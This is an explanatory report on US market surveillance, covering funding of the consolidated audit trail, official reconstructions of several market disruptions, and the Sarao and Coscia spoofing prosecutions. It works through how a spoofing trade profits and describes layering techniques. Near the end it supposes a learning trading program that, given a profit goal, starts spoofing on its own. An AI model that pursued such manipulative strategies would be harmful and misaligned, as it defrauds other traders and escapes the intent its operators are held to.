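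Firms must keep their own records for only three years, which makes the central database more important. If a case took five years to bring, a firm might have discarded its copies, and investigators would depend on whatever the SEC had kept.

The proposal would also simplify decisions, because the SEC could change the system without first getting rival exchanges to agree to amend their joint plan. Brokers would still have no vote, though the SEC expects to create new advisory committees or working groups. Before any of this could happen, the SROs would have to transfer the system's assets and get approval to end their plan. The SEC has not settled the terms of the transfer or chosen an operator. SIFMA suggested keeping FINRA CAT, which would avoid another change of builder like the one in 2019.

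### Money from Congress

The SEC wants to pay for the audit trail with money that Congress approves each year. SIFMA, the brokers' association, had asked for this in June, according to its *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and the stock exchange MEMX also supported it in their responses to the concept release. Brokers and exchanges had argued for years over the bill, but they agree on this plan, under which all of them would stop paying the current audit trail fees. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* recommended adding the cost to the SEC's budget request for fiscal year 2027.

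Investors would probably still pay in the end. Under section 31 of the Exchange Act, the SEC collects fees from the SROs to recover the money Congress gives it. The SROs pass these fees on to their members, who pass them on to their customers. The fees depend on the dollar value of sales rather than the number of shares, so an investor selling 100 expensive shares would contribute more than one selling 100 cheap shares.

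Supporters of congressional funding expect Congress to control costs better than the SROs did. The SEC would have to defend the audit trail's budget alongside its other spending, and Congress could refuse to pay for features it considered wasteful or intrusive. Having Congress decide on the money would also answer part of Citadel's legal argument. But an appropriation would not necessarily amount to the clear authorization that Citadel says the system needs, and it would not address the privacy objection. Congress could also deny the system the money it needs without voting to abolish it.

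Annual funding would also expose the audit trail to government shutdowns. When Congress fails to pass a budget, agencies that depend on annual funding must suspend most of their work. The shutdown in October and November 2025 lasted 43 days, and the SEC furloughed most of its staff. The SROs were paying for the audit trail at the time, so it did not depend on Congress. If the audit trail had to stop during a future shutdown, brokers and exchanges could send their records later, but regulators might have no linked data if the market crashed in the meantime. The SEC could reduce this risk by paying the operator in advance, if Congress allowed it.

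Comments on the proposal are due by January 25, 2027. In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that the changes were unlikely before late 2027. That would leave a few months before the SROs lose the right to bill brokers. If the new arrangement is not ready by March 31, 2028, the SROs will have to pay the whole cost again unless the SEC extends the interim model or finds another way to fund the system.

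## Whether later market disruptions were reconstructed faster

The SEC intended the consolidated audit trail (CAT) to help regulators "more efficiently and effectively analyze and reconstruct market events". Regulators' published accounts of several disruptions since 2010 draw on very different data and offer a rough test of that claim. The CAT did not exist for the earlier events, but the SEC and the CFTC had acquired other tools by then.

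### Tools that arrived before the audit trail

The SEC's large-trader rule of 2011 requires the biggest traders to register, get an identification number from the SEC and give it to every broker they use. According to the SEC's 2026 concept release, the rule covers anyone who trades two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a month. The SEC can request all the trades under a trader's number through the blue-sheet system. Brokers must also supply records for customers they have reason to believe should have registered. The number helps investigators add up what one firm bought and sold, but it doesn't help them find the bids the firm canceled, because blue sheets omit them.

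In 2013 the SEC started using MIDAS, a system it bought from the trading-technology firm Tradeworx. MIDAS collects the detailed data feeds that exchanges sell to traders, which record times in millionths of a second but do not identify who is trading. SEC staff could use it to see order books from all the stock exchanges in one place, whereas in 2010 they had to assemble them by hand. The SEC got this tool within three years of the crash because the exchanges already produced the feeds, so rivals did not have to agree on a design.

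The CFTC already received complete order records from CME but often did not know who owned or controlled an account. Before 2013, clearing firms had to identify an account's owner mainly when the account held a large position at the end of the day. A high-frequency trader that closed its positions before then could trade large volumes without triggering a report. The CFTC's ownership and control rule of 2013 extended the duty to any account that trades 50 or more contracts in a day. Firms found the new forms difficult to complete, and CFTC staff repeatedly postponed parts of the rule.

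### The fight over source code

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required some trading firms to register, limit the orders their programs could send, and test the programs before using them. The firms would also have had to keep the programs' source code available for the CFTC and the Justice Department to inspect without a subpoena.

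Trading firms objected most to the inspections. A firm can challenge a subpoena in court before handing anything over, and a firm's source code may be its most valuable secret. Firms also doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe from hackers. In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would require its staff to get either a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo still opposed it because a vote would let the agency avoid the subpoena process. He became acting chairman two months later, and the CFTC never adopted the proposal.

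The CFTC formally withdrew Regulation AT in 2020. It instead adopted short principles that require futures exchanges to have rules for preventing and detecting disruptions caused by electronic trading, and to tell the agency about significant disruptions.

Order records don't show why a trading program stopped trading, so in 2010 the staffs had to ask the firms. With a program's source code, its settings and the data it had received, an investigator could run it again and see what made it cancel its bids. The CFTC can still subpoena code, but only after it knows which firm to investigate, and the firm may have changed the program by then.

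### Treasury securities on October 15, 2014

On the morning of October 15, 2014, the price of US Treasury securities rose sharply and fell back within twelve minutes. The yield on the ten-year note, which falls when its price rises, dropped from 2.02 percent at 9:33 to 1.86 percent about six minutes later. By 9:45 it was back at 1.99 percent. Five agencies investigated and, 271 days after the event, published their findings in U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015).

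Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30. The staffs estimated that a surprise of that size would normally lower the yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but the yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. The twelve-minute swing began more than half an hour later, with no further news.

The staffs had much better data than the SEC had for stocks in 2010. CME and the two main electronic platforms for trading between dealers, BrokerTec and eSpeed, supplied orders and trades with the participants' identities. The staffs could use these records to rebuild the order books to the millisecond. They also obtained data for 16 other days, four of them volatile, to tell which behavior was unusual.

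The staffs found no equivalent of the large fund that sold E-minis in 2010. Traders' holdings changed only modestly during the twelve minutes. The order book for the ten-year note had shrunk to about 20 percent of its average size that year. Banks widened their spreads and for a time offered almost no Treasuries for sale on the electronic platforms, while firms trading with their own money kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller amounts. Cancellations surged just before the swing and slowed the futures exchange's systems, but the staffs could not establish whether this contributed to the swing.

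The U.S. Treasury and the other agencies found no single apparent cause and called their findings preliminary. There may have been no single cause to find, but the data also left out trades between dealers and their customers, interest-rate swaps, and options. Some traders suspected that dealers had been hedging options positions, which would have made them buy Treasuries as prices rose. The agencies' staffs had little data to check this.

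### Stocks on August 24, 2015

US stocks fell steeply when trading opened on Monday, August 24, 2015. The S&P 500 fund SPY was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 but had risen above its opening price by 9:40. Exchanges paused trading in individual securities more than 1,200 times, mostly in exchange-traded products, which include ETFs. Some investors' stop-loss orders, meant to sell after a 15 percent fall, were executed only after a 30 percent fall, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

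SEC staff published an 88-page research note on December 29, a date given in National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016). That was 127 days after the event, somewhat faster than the 147 days taken in 2010.

The note convincingly explained why a market-wide safeguard had not worked. Under the exchanges' rules, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent. The index generally uses prices from each stock's home exchange, and by 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38 percent of its companies in the index. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the others. Its largest fall was therefore 5.2 percent, according to the summary of the note in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The shares held by SPY fell 8 percent when valued at the latest trade prices from all markets, so an index calculated that way would probably have triggered the halt.

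The staff could establish this from prices, without knowing who had traded. The note's other main findings concerned volume, order books and trading pauses. The note shows that much of the early volume came from sellers who paid little attention to Friday's prices, but does not identify those sellers or give their reasons. InvestmentNews quoted a complaint that regulators "still don't know what the hell happened".

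The SEC had not finished its review. In January 2016, SEC lawyer Daniel Gray described the note as a way to publish the data before looking for conclusions (Markets Media, *Aug. 24 Regulatory Review Continues*, 2016). The following month, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) used public data to study why 302 of 1,569 ETFs had paused. Consultants then examined the effects on options and futures in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). More than two years after the event, the SEC still described that analysis as exploratory and its findings as preliminary.

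### GameStop in January 2021

The GameStop episode was an early test of the audit trail. In January 2021 the retailer's share price soared as small investors encouraged one another online to buy. The number of accounts trading the stock rose from 10,000 to almost 900,000 in a few weeks, according to Fortune (2021). On January 28 several brokers temporarily stopped customers from buying more. The SEC (2021) published its staff's report on October 18, 263 days after those restrictions.

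SEC staff concluded that enthusiasm for the company, rather than purchases by short sellers, had sustained the rise in its share price. Many people had blamed a short squeeze, in which short sellers buy shares back to limit their losses as the price rises, and their buying pushes it up further. The staff used CAT data to identify accounts with large short positions and then looked at what those accounts bought.

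Six critics, most of them academics, disputed this in *An Academic Critique of the SEC's GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). The staff's CAT sample began on December 24, 2020, so the staff had calculated each account's position by adding up its trades from that date. Suppose a fund sold 1 million borrowed shares on December 10 and bought back 200,000 on January 5. It would still have been short 800,000 shares in mid-January, but the staff's method would have missed the original sale and shown it as owning 200,000. Its purchases later that month would not have counted as purchases by a short seller.

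The critics also objected that the staff had studied accounts instead of customers, because someone with accounts at two brokers would appear twice. They asked why the staff had not used the CAT's customer IDs. The IDs were probably not ready, since the SEC's phased schedule did not require brokers to report full customer information until 2022.

A second dispute was about which options to count when looking for a gamma squeeze, a question of interpretation that more CAT data would not settle. In a gamma squeeze, options market makers push up a share price by buying shares to hedge. This can happen when they sell call options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a set price. SEC staff found no evidence of a squeeze, partly because market makers had been buying calls and most of the growth in options trading came from customers buying puts, which give the right to sell. The critics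 replied that puts can have the same effect. A market maker that sells a put usually hedges by selling shares short, and it buys some of them back if the price rises.

The critics found signs of substantial buying by short sellers in public data on share lending, which went back further than the SEC's sample. However, they admitted they could not measure the squeeze or identify the traders without the SEC's confidential records. SEC commissioners Peirce and Roisman (2021) also had doubts, writing in *Statement by Commissioners Peirce and Roisman on Staff Report* that few conclusions could be drawn from the data.

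### The NYSE opening of January 24, 2023

The New York Stock Exchange normally opens each stock with an auction that collects waiting orders and sets a single price. On January 24, 2023, it skipped the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. Trading in 84 of them soon paused because their first trades were far from prices elsewhere. The exchange later canceled about 4,341 trades.

The cause was a mistake the night before, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026). NYSE staff had turned on the backup trading system for maintenance. When they tried to shut it down, they sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. An automatic check failed, but staff thought they knew why and marked the problem as resolved. The backup system then sent out quotes with a price of zero for the 2,824 securities. Staff noticed overnight that both systems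 were running and restarted the main one. But a separate data system had stored the zero quotes, and the main system treated them as proof that the auctions had already taken place.

At 9:48 a.m. the NYSE announced that all its systems were operational. Two minutes later an SEC official called, and the exchange attributed the pauses to a client's quotes. Its staff discovered the missing auctions at about 10:09 a.m., 39 minutes after the opening. The next day the NYSE published a statement identifying the cause as a manual error involving its backup system, carried by Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023).

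The SEC issued its order on March 6, 2026, 1,137 days after the event. The order settled an enforcement case, so that delay is a poor measure of how long the reconstruction took. The SEC found that the NYSE had no written procedure for checking whether its auctions had taken place. The exchange accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Better order records would not have helped much in finding the cause. The audit trail can show that trades took place without an auction, but it does not record a shutdown command sent to the wrong system or a failed check that staff dismissed. The NYSE found the cause quickly because it had its own system records and employees to question. The SEC's first information came from the NYSE and was incomplete.

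### Comparing the accounts

| Event | Main public account | Days after the event | Main data | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 6, 2010 | CFTC and SEC staff report | 147 | CME's order records, separate stock-market records and interviews | How much of the fall the fund's sale caused |
| Treasury securities, October 15, 2014 | Five-agency staff report | 271 | Orders and trades with participants identified, but no customer trades with dealers | What started the swing |
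| Stocks, August 24, 2015 | SEC staff research note | 127 | Prices, volume, order books and trading pauses | Who sold and why |
| GameStop, January 2021 | SEC staff report | 263, from January 28 | CAT data from December 24, 2020, and other market data | How much short sellers and options hedging raised the price |
| NYSE opening, January 24, 2023 | NYSE statement; SEC order | 1; 1,137 | The exchange's own records | Little about the cause |

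Official accounts did not become consistently faster after 2010. The GameStop report, which used CAT data, took almost twice as long as the 2010 report. The report on the Treasury market took even longer, although the agencies had detailed order records. These cases suggest that better records are not enough to produce a quick public explanation.

It is weaker evidence of how long investigators needed for their analysis. Five agencies had to prepare a joint report on the Treasury market. The GameStop report included discussions of general market policy that took time to write and review, and that Peirce and Roisman considered a distraction. The two commissioners also thanked the staff for keeping them fully informed during the trading. Regulators clearly knew a good deal about GameStop long before October, just as the CFTC had identified the large seller within five days in 2010.

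The events also differed in length and in the questions they raised. GameStop's rise lasted for weeks, while the Treasury market's swing was over in twelve minutes. Investigators tended to get clear answers when they asked which safeguard or system had failed, but much less certain answers when they asked why people had bought or sold. With so few events to compare, the type of question could explain more of the difference between investigations than the quality of the data.

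A sudden fall in stocks after the CAT's completion in July 2024 would be a better test. Regulators would need to publish when they received linked orders and when they reached their main findings, as well as the date of their report. None of the events in the table provides that evidence. The GameStop report used the CAT when it was new and had only a few weeks of data from before the peak.

### What the audit trail has done for enforcement

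The CAT's benefits are easier to see in enforcement, where investigators need to connect particular orders. As an example of the CAT's use, CNA cited a case the SEC brought in December 2022 over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. The SEC alleged that a trader at a large asset manager told an accomplice about the manager's coming orders, and that the accomplice traded ahead of them and took his profit once they had moved the price.

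Because one well-timed trade could be luck, investigators look for the same sequence in many stocks, which means comparing the times of orders from people who use different brokers. The CAT is well suited to this. But the alleged scheme lasted several years, and brokers began reporting only in June 2020, so investigators would have needed other records for the earlier trades. CAT data was useful in this case, but the case doesn't show how much time it saved.

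The SEC also uses the CAT to investigate spoofing and layering, a form of spoofing that uses orders at several prices. The 2026 concept release did not state how many cases depended on the data or how long those cases took.

In June 2026 the stock exchanges told the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback" for the CAT (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). Some of them had an interest in stressing its importance because they wanted the SEC to take over the system and its funding. But the SEC agrees that no other source has order-level data from across the stock and options markets. With OATS retired, regulators who lost the CAT would have to request order records from each exchange and broker and match them, as they did in 2010.

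## How spoofing works and why Navinder Sarao was charged only in 2015

US authorities did not charge Navinder Sarao, a London trader, until 2015, but missing order records cannot explain most of the delay. CME had records of every E-mini order from May 6, 2010, including those that never traded. For more than two hours before the crash, Sarao accounted for at least a fifth of all the contracts offered for sale in the order book.

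### How a false order makes money

Spoofing depends on orders that the trader never intends to execute, according to the law firm Milbank's *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets* (2016). Suppose a trader named Max tries it in E-minis, where one tick is worth $12.50 per contract. The table shows the number of contracts at each price.

| Price | At the start | Max adds false offers | Other traders react |
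|---|---|---|---|
| 1,171.25 | 40 offered | 340 offered | 40 offered |
| 1,171.00 | 40 offered | 340 offered | 40 offered |
| 1,170.75 | 40 offered | 40 offered | 40 offered |
| 1,170.50 | 40 offered | 40 offered | 340 offered |
| 1,170.25 | 40 offered | 40 offered | 340 offered |
| 1,170.00 | 40 bid | 40 bid | 40 offered |
| 1,169.75 | 40 bid | 40 bid | 40 offered |
| 1,169.50 | 40 bid | 40 bid | 40 offered |
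| 1,169.25 | 40 bid | 40 bid | 40 bid |
| 1,169.00 | 40 bid | 40 bid | 40 bid |

Max first sells 20 contracts at 1,170.00, hoping to buy them back for less, and another buyer soon replaces the bids he filled. He then offers 300 contracts at 1,171.00 and 300 at 1,171.25, although he does not want to sell them. His offers raise the number of contracts for sale in the book from 200 to 800, while there are still bids for 200.

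Other traders take this as a sign that the price will fall. Buyers cancel their bids at the top three prices and sellers lower their offers, so the best offer drops from 1,170.25 to 1,169.50. Max's program moves his 600 contracts down, keeping them three and four ticks above the best offer. He buys the 40 contracts on offer at 1,169.50 and uses 20 of them to close his earlier sale, which earns him half a point, or $25, per contract.

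Then he cancels the false offers. The imbalance disappears, the price returns to 1,170.00, and he sells the other 20 contracts at that price for the same gain. He has made $1,000 before fees. The traders who sold to him at 1,169.50 got $1,000 less than they would have at 1,170.00. In a real market the reaction would usually be smaller and less certain, so a spoofer repeats the trick many times.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) explains why other traders react to spoof orders. They can see the total number of contracts at each of the ten best prices on either side of the E-mini book, but usually not the individual orders, so they cannot tell that most of the supply comes from one person. Many traders and trading programs compare total bids with total offers to guess where the price will go next.

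Max's main risk is that somebody accepts his false offers. If a large buyer took all 600 and the price then rose by another point, he would lose $30,000. He therefore has to keep the offers close enough to the market for other traders to see them, but he must cancel or move them before the price reaches them.

Canceling an order is legal, and market makers do it constantly. But to prove spoofing, the CFTC has to show that a trader placed an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", according to a JD Supra (2015) commentary on the Sarao case.

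### The program Sarao asked for

Sarao traded from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport, using commercial software. In June 2009 he asked his broker to put him in touch with a technician who could add features to it. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015), he wanted "a cancel if close function", which would cancel an order if the market approached it, and a way to enter several orders at different prices with one click. By November he was thanking the software company for a version that placed offers three, four, five and six prices away from the best offer, and he asked for the code so he could make new versions himself.

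Prosecutors called this technique dynamic layering. When Sarao switched it on, the program typically placed five large sell orders at neighboring prices, at least two ticks above the best offer. If the best offer moved, the program usually moved the orders by the same amount in less than half a second, according to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016).

The CFTC compared these orders with those of other traders on twelve days that it had picked as examples.

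| | Sarao's layered orders | Other traders' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Average number of changes | 161 | Less than 1 |
| Canceled without any trade | Over 99 percent | Under 49 percent, for orders of similar size |

Sarao admitted to three other techniques. An exchange fills the earliest orders at a given price first. Sarao had a second program that added one contract to his order whenever somebody else joined the line behind him, which sent his order to the back, where it was unlikely to trade. He also placed orders by hand for 2,000 contracts, the largest size CME allowed, and canceled most of them within two seconds. The third technique was to leave orders for hundreds of contracts a level or two away from the best price while he traded on the other side of the market. The CFTC's complaint describes many such orders for 188 or 289 contracts.

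Between 2009 and 2014, Sarao switched on the layering program about 3,653 times and placed some 19,888 orders with it. He agreed that the four techniques had earned him at least $12,871,587.26, three-quarters of it from layering. He made roughly $40 million from all his E-mini trading from 2010 to 2014, a figure that news reports often mistakenly give as his profits from spoofing alone.

### His orders on May 6

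Sarao first switched on the program at 10:20 a.m. Eastern time, with four sell orders for a total of 2,100 contracts, and canceled them six minutes later. The longest cycle began at 12:17 p.m. and ended less than a minute before the steepest part of the crash.

| Time (Eastern) | Sarao's orders | E-mini market |
|---|---|---|
| 12:17 p.m. | Five layered sell orders, 3,000 contracts in total | Prices already falling that day |
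| 1:33 p.m. | First of 135 additional sell orders for 188 or 289 contracts | |
| 2:13 p.m. | Sixth layered order, making 3,600 contracts | |
| 2:32 p.m. | Layering still on | The large fund's program starts selling |
| 2:40:12 p.m. | All layered orders canceled | Down 3.61 percent since 12:17 |
| 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. | Last of the 188- and 289-contract orders placed by 2:45 | Falls about 3 percent |
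| 2:45:28 p.m. | | CME pauses trading for five seconds |

During this cycle the program changed or replaced the layered orders more than 19,000 times, and none of them traded. They made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the book. When Sarao canceled them, they were almost as large as all the bids in the book combined. He also canceled 132 of the 135 smaller orders before they traded.

Sarao also did a large amount of real trading, buying and selling 62,077 contracts during the cycle. His net profit for the day was $879,018, barely more than the $876,823 he had made two days earlier, when there was no crash.

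### From the first warning to the sentence

The first warning came more than a year before the crash, and Sarao's court case ended almost a decade after it. The cause of the delay changed over that period.

| Date | Event | Main reason for the wait that followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2009 to March 2010 | CME questions Sarao and complains to his broker | Nobody examined his orders as a whole |
| May 6, 2010 | The crash, and a warning letter from CME | Nobody searched the order records for his pattern |
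| By about early 2013 | An outside analyst reports the pattern to the CFTC | Proof of intent, new and untested law, and evidence abroad |
| February 11, 2015 | An FBI agent swears a sealed criminal complaint | The border: police had to arrest him in London |
| April 21, 2015 | British police arrest Sarao | The border: he fought extradition |
| November 9, 2016 | Sarao pleads guilty in Chicago | His cooperation with prosecutors |
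| January 28, 2020 | A judge sentences him | – |

CME first contacted Sarao in March 2009 about orders he had entered and canceled before the market opened, which appeared to affect the expected opening price. On March 23, 2010, the exchange complained to his broker that he had caused 1,613 rejection messages in five minutes. The FBI agent in the case believed other traders had been trying to trade with orders Sarao had already canceled.

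The broker's compliance staff saw that Sarao was using an automated program and deleting a "huge amount of orders a second". The broker told him this was not allowed. Sarao apologized and said he had only been showing a friend what high-frequency traders did all day. On May 6, the day of the crash, CME wrote to him about the older matter of his orders before the opening and told him to place them in good faith. He told his broker that he had called the exchange "and told em to kiss my ass".

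In July 2010 the German futures exchange Eurex asked Sarao whether he entered and deleted orders automatically. He replied that he did everything by hand and that his orders were "100% at risk, 100% of the time". His emails to the software company would have shown otherwise, but Eurex did not have them. The exchanges asked sensible questions about particular incidents, but none of them seems to have compared his answers with his orders over several months.

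The CFTC and SEC staffs missed him as well. They did not blame a manipulator in their 2010 report, and Andrei Kirilenko, the CFTC's former chief economist, later told Bloomberg that investigators may have missed Sarao because they were not looking at the right data. Trade records would have shown the contracts he bought and sold that afternoon, but not the 3,600 he offered and withdrew. The CFTC's early search for accounts with unusually large long or short positions was also unlikely to find him, because he normally ended the day holding no contracts.

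The difficulty of spotting wrongdoing in fast markets only partly explains the five-year delay in charging Sarao, though Miedema and Saphir (2015) took the delay as a sign of that difficulty in *Delayed flash crash arrest may herald future spoofing detection woes*. The broker Themis Trading argued on its blog that spoofers should be much easier to find on a single exchange than in the fragmented stock market, and that CME owed an explanation. Eric Hunsader of Nanex told the public radio station WFDD that the pattern was one of the first things his company noticed in the data. He said this after the arrest, when the pattern was easier to recognize, but large orders that follow the price for two hours stand out once somebody plots them.

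According to getAbstract's summary of Liam Vaughan's book *Flash Crash*, the person who reported Sarao to the CFTC was a Chicago trader. He was testing a new system on data from the day of the crash when he saw large sell orders that moved with the market and never traded. The Spectator describes him as a junior employee of a trading house. His lawyers, Hagens Berman, said he spent hundreds of hours on the analysis and that his complaint led to the case. The firm has an interest in stressing his part because it represents whistleblowers, but other accounts agree that the case began with him.

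The date of his report is not public. International Business Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the authorities took more than two years to prepare the charges, so they had probably started by early 2013. If so, the pattern went unreported for up to two years and nine months after the crash, more than half the time between the crash and the charges against Sarao.

Sarao would have been easy to identify once someone had spotted the spoofing pattern. Every order on CME's system carried a Tag 50 ID, a code that a broker had assigned to an individual trader. An outsider could find the pattern in anonymous data, and the CFTC could use the code to match it to a person.

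Proving what he intended took longer. The government hired consultants to examine nearly 400 days of his trading and a finance professor to study its effect on prices. Investigators collected emails from his brokers and software suppliers. In May 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority sent Sarao a questionnaire on the CFTC's behalf. He called himself "an old school point and click prop trader" and claimed he rarely used orders that moved with the market. He later admitted this was false.

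The law was also new. Congress banned spoofing by name in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The ban took effect on July 16, 2011, so the spoofing count in the CFTC's complaint starts on that date. For earlier conduct, the CFTC had to prove manipulation, which meant showing that Sarao could influence the price, intended to do so, and caused an artificial price. The prosecutors' spoofing count covers only the morning of March 10, 2014. For his trading on May 6, 2010, which predated the ban, the authorities relied on older offenses such as fraud and price manipulation.

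The CFTC filed its complaint on April 17, 2015 and kept it sealed until Sarao's arrest four days later, according to a CFTC press release (2015). Sarao lost an extradition hearing in London on March 23, 2016, Morris (2016) reported in Fortune, and continued to appeal. Britain sent him to the United States on November 7, more than eighteen months after the arrest. Two days later he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing.

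The sentencing guidelines suggested 78 to 97 months in prison. Under the plea agreement, the court postponed the sentence until Sarao had finished helping prosecutors with other investigations. In January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British jail and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had not asked for more prison time.

### Michael Coscia came first

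Michael Coscia, who ran a New Jersey firm called Panther Energy Trading, was charged with spoofing before Sarao, who is sometimes described as the first. In July 2013 the CFTC penalized Coscia and his firm under the new ban, and they agreed to pay $2.8 million. A federal grand jury in Chicago indicted him in October 2014, six months before Sarao's arrest. A jury convicted Coscia in November 2015, and he was later sentenced to three years in prison. Sarao was the second person convicted of criminally spoofing US futures markets, as Reuters' *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported.

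Coscia's program placed a small order that he wanted filled and much larger orders on the other side of the market, which it canceled within a fraction of a second. The programmer who wrote it testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as a decoy. Such testimony can establish intent more directly than any analysis of the orders.

The trading he was charged over took place between August and October 2011. The CFTC sanctioned him less than two years after he stopped, and prosecutors indicted him after about three. He lived in the United States and did all of his trading after the ban took effect, so his case lacked two of the obstacles in Sarao's. The comparison suggests that authorities could bring a spoofing case in two or three years once they knew where to look, although two cases are too few to establish a normal speed.

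Regulators had also punished similar conduct in the stock market. FOW's *The FBI, spoofing and the curious case of Nav Sarao* noted that FINRA charged traders at Trillium Trading with layering in 2010 and that the SEC charged people at Visionary Trading in 2014. Both cases ended in fines. The article called the FBI's involvement in Sarao's case "baffling", although Congress had already made spoofing in futures a crime and Coscia was awaiting trial for it.

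### Whether Sarao helped cause the crash

Sarao's arrest was the first time US regulators alleged that manipulation had played a role in the flash crash, according to Fortune (2015). The CFTC alleged that his orders contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and that the imbalance contributed to the conditions in which prices fell. It did not allege that he alone caused the crash. Lofchie reported in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* that Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at Berkeley, supported the claim about the imbalance in a court declaration.

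The prosecutors' consultants studied a sample of days in April and May 2010. When Sarao's layering was switched off, the average imbalance between buy and sell orders was about 500 contracts. When it was on, sell orders exceeded buy orders by an average of 3,000. But his own false orders often totaled 2,000 to 3,600 contracts, so they could account for the whole difference. He changed the order book, but we can't tell from these figures how many other traders reacted.

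The government's expert concluded that the E-mini typically fell while Sarao's program was on and rebounded when it was turned off, which supports the charge that he manipulated prices. On May 6, however, he canceled the layered orders at 2:40:12 and the price then collapsed, although by the expert's pattern it should have risen.

He had also run the program for long periods on the days before.

| Day in 2010 | Minutes with layering on | Net profit |
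|---|---|---|
| April 27 | 212 | $821,389 |
| May 4 | 200 | $876,823 |
| May 5 | 254 | $435,185 |
| May 6 | Over 265 | $879,018 |

Sarao was more active on May 6 than the table suggests. His order changes that day involved more than 20 million contracts, counting a contract again each time he moved it, compared with about 7.4 million on May 4. Still, several hours of layering had not been enough to crash the market on the other days. May 6 also had bad news from Greece, thin order books and a fund selling 75,000 contracts.

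Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who reconstructed the order book millisecond by millisecond, thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. In reporting their study, Fortune (2016) took the view that he "probably didn't, and couldn't" have done it. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* went too far in taking the study to mean that the charges were probably overblown. A trader can manipulate a market on the day of a crash without causing the crash. The study concerned the cause of the crash, while most of the charges concerned Sarao's intent and his effect on prices on many separate days.

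The government could reply to the point about timing that two hours of false supply may have led some traders to sell early and others to bid less, leaving fewer buyers when the fund's program began selling. Canceling the false offers would not have brought those buyers back at once. Sarao's 188- and 289-contract orders may also have continued into the collapse. This is plausible, but nobody can rerun the day without his orders to test it. A simulation is the closest substitute, and its result depends on assumptions about how other traders would have behaved.

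Sarao's admissions do not settle whether he caused the crash either. The factual statement in his plea agreement covers his orders on May 6 but does not mention the crash. In the civil settlement, he accepted the CFTC's allegations and admitted successfully manipulating the E-mini on at least twelve days, including May 6, according to a CFTC press release (2016). His admission is good evidence of his intent, but he could not know any better than anyone else what the market would have done without him.

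Sarao's absence from the 2010 report is only weak evidence in his favor, because investigators had apparently not looked for canceled orders like his. He probably made a weak market look weaker and may have deepened the fall a little, but there is little evidence that the crash would not have happened without him.

### How close the case came to being too late

The CFTC had five years from the crash to bring charges, according to getAbstract. It filed its complaint 19 days before the fifth anniversary. If the analyst had reported a year later, the agency might have had to leave May 6 out of its claim for penalties. It could still have charged Sarao over later days, because he kept trading in much the same way until 2015.

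Prosecutors had somewhat more time. The general limit for federal crimes is also five years, and prosecutors must normally obtain an indictment within that time, since a sealed complaint is not enough. The grand jury indicted Sarao in September 2015, five years and four months after the crash. But Congress allows six years for commodities fraud, and a court can suspend the limit for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from another country.

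Rule 613 required the consolidated audit trail to keep its data searchable for at least five years. If the system had existed in 2010 and covered E-minis, it could have deleted the orders of May 6 about two weeks after Sarao's arrest. The records would have lasted just long enough to charge him, but investigators would have had to copy what they needed for a trial before any deletion.

Under the three-year minimum that the SEC has proposed for firms' own records, brokers could have discarded their records of May 6 in May 2013, when the investigation had probably only recently begun. Broker records mattered in this case because one of Sarao's later brokers had noted which program sent each order. Those notes showed that more than 99 percent of the layered orders came from the automated program, which he rarely used for anything else.

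The best evidence of Sarao's intent was even older. He sent emails asking for the "cancel if close" function in June 2009, five years and eight months before the FBI agent quoted them in the criminal complaint.

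## Proving intent when a trading program learned to manipulate

The US ban on spoofing depends on intent. Prosecutors could prove intent against Navinder Sarao and Michael Coscia partly because both men had told programmers what they wanted. A firm can instead give a learning program a goal, such as profit, and let it find its own strategy. If that program starts to spoof, investigators may have a record of every order and still find nobody who intended to cancel them.

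### What proved intent against Sarao and Coscia

Sarao put his plan in writing. In a February 2009 email that the US Department of Justice (2015) quoted in its indictment, he explained what he wanted the software to do when he stood to gain from a fall in the market: "I want to spoof it" down. Four months later, he asked for the "cancel if close" function.

The design of Coscia's trading programs was important evidence of his intent. The programs canceled their large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or once somebody had filled part of them, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld*. When the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction in 2017, it wrote that the programs' settings "clearly indicate an intent to cancel", in a passage that the law firm Perkins Coie reproduced.

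The court also relied on Coscia's trading record. On CME, other traders filled 35.61 percent of his small orders but only 0.08 percent of his large ones, the National Law Review reported. During the two months he used the software, he made 96 percent of all cancellations in Brent oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange.

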